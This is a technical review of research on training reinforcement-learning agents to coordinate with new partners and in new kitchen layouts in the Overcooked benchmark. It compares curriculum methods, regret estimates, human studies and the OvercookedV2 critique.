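*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the research version of Overcooked, which simplifies a commercial video game. Two cooks share a small grid of floor and counters, with pots, a serving area and dispensers for onions and dishes. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, fill a dish and serve it, which earns each of them 20 points. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

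The layout determines how much the cooks depend on each other. In a roomy kitchen, each cook can make soup alone as long as the two don't get in each other's way. In Counter Circuit, a corridor runs around a central counter. The cooks can walk clockwise or anticlockwise, or pass onions across the counter. They do badly if they choose incompatible routines.

Most studies train and test agents in the same five kitchens, where an agent can memorise the positions of the pots and dispensers. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents with varied partners in a single kitchen, then tested them in 100 others, where the agents scored zero every time. A full test therefore has to change the partner and the kitchen at the same time.

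### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this. The teacher places up to 15 walls, the two cooks, and one or two of each kind of station. It may produce a kitchen where nobody can make soup, and about a quarter of random kitchens are like this. The test kitchens are the usual five and 32 others, most of which are mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of simple layouts.

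Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared domain randomisation, Robust PLR, ACCEL and a version of PAIRED that trains a population of students. None of these methods chooses partners, so the experiment tested curricula over kitchens only. They left out MAESTRO because they considered its way of choosing opponents hard to adapt to cooperation. Each method had five training runs of about 400 million steps. The table gives the average returns for the best of three network designs when the students played with copies of themselves.

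| Training | Five standard kitchens | 32 other kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Robust PLR | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| Directly on the five standard kitchens | 216.8 | – |

A soup is worth 20 points, and even PAIRED's students averaged less than one soup per game in the standard kitchens. They served at least two in only 14.6% of games. With unfamiliar partners, they often did only slightly better than an agent that acts at random.

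PAIRED, Robust PLR and ACCEL all favour high regret, but PAIRED did best and the other two did worse than random selection. The result also depended on the network. With a simpler one, students trained with PAIRED scored 0.5 and those trained on random kitchens scored 2.8.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that such a complicated game needs a teacher that learns to construct levels, as PAIRED's does. This argument doesn't explain why random kitchens were better than replayed ones. A possible reason is that the student rarely serves soup early in training, and the usual regret scores stay near zero in any kitchen where it has never served one. Replay would then favour kitchens where the student already succeeds, which would fit the researchers' observation that the methods drifted towards very simple kitchens.

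### A curriculum of low returns

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, by You, Ha and colleagues, did adapt MAESTRO to Overcooked. The students still train with frozen copies of themselves, each with its own buffer of 1,000 levels, but the buffers keep the kitchens with the lowest returns. The rule for the preferred partner becomes

top partner = arg min over π′ in 𝔅 of [ min over θ in Λ(π′) of Return(θ, π′) ]

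where 𝔅 is the population and Λ(π′) is the buffer of partner π′, as in MAESTRO. The teacher looks for the kitchen and partner with which the student earned least, without asking how much a best response would have earned.

You et al. generated 6,000 kitchens of 7×5 cells and used a path-finding algorithm to check that the stations in each were reachable. They compared their method with MAESTRO and with self-play versions of Robust PLR and domain randomisation, training agents three times with each method. They tested the agents in five unseen kitchens of increasing difficulty, alongside a human proxy, a program adjusted to act like recorded human players.

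Choosing by low return gave the best results with the proxy in all five kitchens. Robust PLR also improved in all five when it scored kitchens by low return instead of regret. In a separate cross-play test, MAESTRO and Robust PLR did worse on average than domain randomisation, which trains students in random kitchens with copies of themselves.

Twenty people then played with the agents. The low-return students earned the most in the four easier kitchens but not in the hardest one, where the participants also had no clear favourite. This exception is a concern because the method concentrates on difficult kitchens, but data from one kitchen and 20 people are too limited to explain it.

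The researchers also examined the kitchens that the two methods stored for the first frozen partner, grading each by the average reward that a trained agent earned there with the human proxy. As training went on, MAESTRO's buffer filled with easy kitchens, while the share of very hard ones grew in the low-return buffer. The growth in very hard kitchens is partly a result of the method's design, since it stores kitchens where agents earn little. MAESTRO's shift towards easy kitchens is more informative, because selecting for high regret should not favour kitchens that the student has nearly mastered.

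### Whether regret was at fault

You et al. argue that regret does not suit cooperation because cooperating agents need to achieve a shared goal rather than minimise regret, and because regret measures a missed opportunity without considering coordination. But cooperative regret includes every point lost through poor coordination, and the minimax-regret guarantee doesn't require a zero-sum game.

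Their experiments tested only one estimate of regret, positive value loss (PVL), which measures how far the student's results exceed its own predictions. In a game like Overcooked, PVL can easily favour kitchens where the student already does well. The invented example below uses a simplified PVL that compares each game's return with the student's prediction at the start of that game.

| Kitchen | Student's average return | Best response's return | True regret | Simplified PVL |
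|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the student serves 7 or 9 soups, equally often | 160 | 180 | 20 | 10 |
| B: the student serves none, but a better cook could serve 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| C: nobody can serve any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The student correctly predicts its average return in each kitchen. In A, half the games beat the prediction by 20 points, so the PVL is 10. In B and C, no game beats the prediction, so the PVL is zero. A teacher using PVL therefore picks A, the easy kitchen, even though B has the highest true regret. MAESTRO's drift may therefore come from PVL rather than from maximising regret. You et al. gave the agents small rewards for steps such as picking up an onion, so a kitchen like B would rarely have a PVL of zero in their experiments, but PVL could still favour kitchens where the student collects many rewards.

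A teacher that selects kitchens for low returns can't distinguish B from C. You et al. had removed kitchens like C in advance, which avoided the main disadvantage of their method. In the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, about 4,000 random kitchens would contain 1,000 unusable ones, enough to fill a whole buffer. These kitchens would never leave the buffer, because their returns would stay at zero however well the student learned to cook.

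The check also covers only kitchens, not partners, so the teacher may keep selecting an early copy of the student that hardly cooks, even if no player could get a high return with it. You et al. acknowledge that selecting for low returns can lead to pairs of kitchen and partner that are too difficult to learn from, and they plan to try a measure of learnability.

Their results are good evidence that low return is a better score than PVL when every kitchen is usable. Settling the dispute over regret itself would require a better estimate of regret, such as one computed from trained best responses. ROTATE uses such an estimate to generate partners, but nobody appears to have tried one in a joint curriculum over kitchens and partners.

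### Choosing pairs with uncertain outcomes

A teacher can also avoid hopeless pairs by choosing those with high learnability, as SFL does with levels. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2025) applies this idea first to partners and then to partners and kitchens together.

Unsupervised Partner Design (UPD) needs no stored population. It makes each partner by mixing the student's current policy with random behaviour:

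partner = ε · random policy + (1 − ε) · student's policy

With ε = 0 the partner is a copy of the student, and with ε = 1 it acts at random. An earlier method, E3T, uses one value of ε throughout training, often 0.5. UPD draws a different value for each partner, and sometimes biases the random part toward certain actions, such as moving left or standing still. The student plays ten games with each candidate partner, and UPD then trains the student with the candidates whose returns varied most.

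These partners can't learn to sabotage the student, because they aren't trained against it. But all their skills come from the student, so they offer little practice with conventions the student has never used. Ruhdorfer and colleagues say the mixtures mainly cover differences in competence and simple preferences for some actions.

UPD favoured partners closer to the student's own policy in Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to fit their movements together more closely, and more random partners in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. The usefulness of a partner therefore depended on the kitchen, much as the difficulty of an opponent in LaserTag depends on the map, and a single setting of ε for all kitchens would not account for this.

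In the five standard kitchens, UPD's students averaged 94.4 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 76.8 for E3T. A version that drew the same kinds of partners at random, without scoring them, averaged 90.0. Most of the improvement over E3T therefore came from varied partners rather than adaptive selection. Almost four fifths of the 4.4 points that selection added came from one kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where the results also varied most between training runs.

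In a study with 12 people, UPD's agents earned more than agents trained by E3T and two other methods, and participants found them less frustrating. The participants did not play with the version that chose partners at random, so the study can't show whether people benefit from choosing partners adaptively during training.

### The joint version

Joint UPD, or JUPD, draws a random kitchen and a random partner, plays several games with them and scores the pair. It then trains the student on the highest-scoring pairs. Because some kitchens allow much higher returns than others, the score divides the variance by the square of the average return:

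score = Var(R) / Mean(R)²

This changes which pairs the teacher prefers. Suppose a pair earns a fixed reward in a share p of games and nothing in the others. The variance alone is proportional to learnability, p(1 − p), and so peaks at 50%. The new score is

p(1 − p) / p² = (1 − p) / p

The score equals 1 when p is 50%, but 19 when p is 5%. The teacher now favours pairs that rarely succeed, as a teacher that selects for low returns would. The formula is undefined for a pair that never succeeds, because its average is zero, so the program can exclude that pair by setting its score to zero. But a pair that makes one soup by luck in ten games scores 9, well above the score of a pair that succeeds half the time. Lucky wins affect MaxMC in a similar way.

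Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested JUPD on a 5×5 version of the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, with unfamiliar partners in three unfamiliar kitchens. Each method trained for a billion steps. (The averages in the last column are the published ones, which differ from the simple means of the three kitchens by up to a point.)

| Method | Kitchens in training | Partners in training | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Average |
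|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPD | Scored with partners | Scored with kitchens | 97.0 | 60.0 | 17.1 | 58.9 |
| DR-DR | Random | Random | 86.4 | 53.6 | 9.7 | 49.9 |
| SFL-E3T | Chosen by learnability | Half random, half student | 81.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 44.0 |
| CEC | Random | Copies of the student | 41.4 | 20.3 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

Comparing JUPD with DR-DR is the most direct test so far of what an adaptive teacher adds in a cooperative joint curriculum. JUPD earned 9 points more, about 18%, and did better in all three kitchens. If DR-DR drew its partners from the same generator, the main difference was the scoring. Scoring requires extra games, so the two methods may have used different amounts of compute for the same number of training steps.

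SFL-E3T, which chose only the kitchens adaptively, did worse than choosing both kitchens and partners at random. This may be because it used a single kind of partner. The comparison included no method that chose one adaptively and varied the other at random, and none that scored kitchens and partners separately. JUPD's lead is therefore clearer evidence for adaptive selection than for scoring kitchens and partners as pairs.

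Random partners made a larger difference than the teacher. DR-DR earned 26 points more than CEC, which also used random kitchens but trained only by self-play. The test may have inflated this gap, because some of its partners acted at random or stood still, and DR-DR's students had practised with very similar ones. In Forced Coordination, where a cook can do little without a competent partner, CEC did better than DR-DR.

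The ICML 2026 version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* adds tests in Level-Based Foraging. It describes UPD's performance as consistently strong, whereas the 2025 version said that UPD consistently outperformed other methods.

### Variety without a teacher

Jha and colleagues introduced cross-environment cooperation (CEC), in which the student plays with a copy of itself in a new random kitchen each game. They wanted to know whether varying the kitchens alone could prepare the student for new partners.

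Their generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the stations at random where the cooks can reach them, and rotates the result, which can produce about 10¹⁷ usable kitchens. Training leaves out the five originals. In cross-play on these five, CEC's students did better on average than agents trained on each one by self-play, by E3T or with a population of partners. They also coped with 100 new kitchens from the generator.

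Eighty people played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CEC's agents scored higher with them than agents trained by self-play or with a population, but lower than E3T's agents, which had trained in the test kitchens. The players still rated CEC's agents as better partners and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that practice in many kitchens teaches an agent to keep out of other people's way, which can lower the score when the person is cooking inefficiently.

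Researchers dispute how new the test kitchens were, since their walls came from the same five layouts used in training. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained CEC and tested it in their 32 other kitchens, it averaged only 0.46 points. Jha and colleagues object that the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge trains agents on impossible kitchens. CEC's results on the two sets of kitchens are compatible if its students learn to handle one family of kitchens well but not kitchens in general.

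Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added varied partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains several agents separately by self-play in random kitchens and keeps frozen copies of each from early, middle and late in training. A new student then trains in random kitchens with partners picked at random from these copies.

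CECP also trains the student to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and its own next action. Because that state depends partly on the other cook, a good prediction requires some idea of what the partner will do. The student maximises

average return − λ · prediction error

where λ sets the weight of the prediction task. Without this task, performance in cross-play fell clearly. Zhang and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine varied partners and kitchens with a standard network, without good results. Random variety may therefore need help from the student's design before it pays off.

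The first test of CECP was a foraging game where two agents score only if they go to the same one of two goals and stay there. The experiment tested new partners and new goal positions both separately and together. With familiar partners and positions, all the methods did well. With new positions, agents that had trained on a single arrangement failed. CEC handled new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new it earned about half as much as CECP. Different CEC agents had evidently settled on different conventions for choosing a goal, despite their varied training.

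In Overcooked, CECP did best on average in cross-play in the five standard kitchens, which it had not seen in training, and it beat CEC in 100 new ones. It also did best when paired with programs that imitate human players. Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people, who each played one game with an agent from each of six methods in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CECP's agents earned significantly more than the others in both kitchens, and participants rated them as more adaptive and less frustrating.

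This human evidence is stronger than that from the studies of low return and UPD, with more participants and eight trained agents per method. However, the test kitchens again share their walls with the training kitchens, and the comparison did not include E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with human partners in the 2025 study.

The agents' behaviour suggests why people found them adaptive. In one Coordination Ring situation, the pot above the student needs one more onion, while the pot next to the student needs two. The student usually puts its onion in the nearer pot when its partner is skilled, since the partner can add the last one, but with a poor partner it tends to finish the upper pot itself so that at least one soup starts cooking.

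By one measure of how differently agents act in the same situation, CECP's partners varied less than CoMeDi's, averaging 0.30 over the standard kitchens compared with 0.43. A less varied population of partners can apparently be more useful if the student meets them in many kitchens and learns to predict what they will do.

### What an adaptive teacher adds

The studies above do not show that adaptive selection generally beats random selection. In Overcooked, teachers using PVL did worse than random selection, while those using low return or uncertain outcomes did better, so the score used for selection matters at least as much as whether the curriculum adapts.

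A teacher also helps less when random levels are already suitable, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found with instructions and levels. Jha and colleagues' generator, which Zhang and colleagues also used, produces only usable kitchens that resemble the standard ones, whereas JUPD had to find useful kitchens among many poor ones.

No study appears to have compared CECP with an adaptive teacher. CECP's tests did not include UPD, JUPD or MAESTRO, and scores cannot be compared across papers because the kitchens and partners differ. CECP would be a good basis for such a comparison because its frozen partners suit both stored scores and trained best responses.

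One group of students could draw partners and kitchens at random, as now. Other groups could use the same partners, generator and prediction task but choose partner-kitchen pairs by regret, low return or learnability. Another group could score partners and kitchens separately. All groups would need the same total number of games, counting games used only for scoring. A second set of runs with unusable kitchens would show whether the teacher's advantage comes mainly from avoiding them.

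### Unfamiliar states and failures of coordination

Even this experiment might not show which method teaches coordination best. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that agents in Overcooked often fail with new partners because they encounter situations they have never seen, rather than because their conventions conflict.

They illustrate the difference with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an even-numbered bulb for one animal and an odd-numbered bulb for the other, and Bob has to guess the animal. The players don't need to agree on a button, because Bob can always identify the animal by whether the bulb's number is odd or even. But if Bob has trained only with an Alice who always presses the first button, he may guess wrong because the other bulbs are unfamiliar. To avoid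 this, he needs to see more bulbs in training rather than learn a shared convention.

To test this in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play. They then trained ten more that started each game from a stored situation. The researchers collected these situations from games between different agents in the group, and collected new ones several times during training. The agents still learned only with copies of themselves. The table gives the agents' average returns with their own copies and with the other agents in their group.

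| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own copy | Ordinary training: other agents | Stored starts: own copy | Stored starts: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two of the five kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well together. In the other three, the stored situations helped a great deal, and in Forced Coordination agents played almost as well with other agents as with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for measuring coordination with new partners.

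The conclusion is strongest for Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, 71 points of the original 118-point gap remain, partly because the agents also got better with their own copies. In Counter Circuit, 44 of 104 points remain. The stored situations also came from games among the same ten agents that later played each other, so each agent had practised in situations that its test partners tend to create. New partners from outside the group would be a harder test.

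The finding could explain CEC's success. Random kitchens expose an agent to many more situations, so it may be less likely to get stuck when a partner leaves a plate in an unusual place. A teacher that selects varied partners or kitchens could help in the same way, without teaching the student anything about conventions. The finding could also explain some of the harm from MAESTRO's drift, since training on easy kitchens may leave out many situations that occur in hard ones.

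How these agents handle unfamiliar situations still matters to the people who play with them. Gessler and colleagues found that some published agents stopped making progress, even in the simplest kitchen, when a person put plates on several counters. An agent that avoids this is a better partner, even if its training didn't teach it to coordinate. The foraging game provides better evidence about conventions, because two agents that can both reach either goal still fail if they choose different ones. In that game, training with varied partners about doubled the return when partners and goal positions were both new.

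Coordination matters more in OvercookedV2 because the cooks see only part of the kitchen and the recipe can change. In some layouts, only one cook can see the recipe, so the other has to learn it from its partner's actions. Gessler and colleagues found that practice in many situations was not enough in these kitchens, and that existing methods struggled most when partners had to work out a convention during the game. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses OvercookedV2 to test agents that adapt to a partner as they play. Joint curricula have not yet been tested this way, though Zhang and colleagues suggest it as a next step for CECP.
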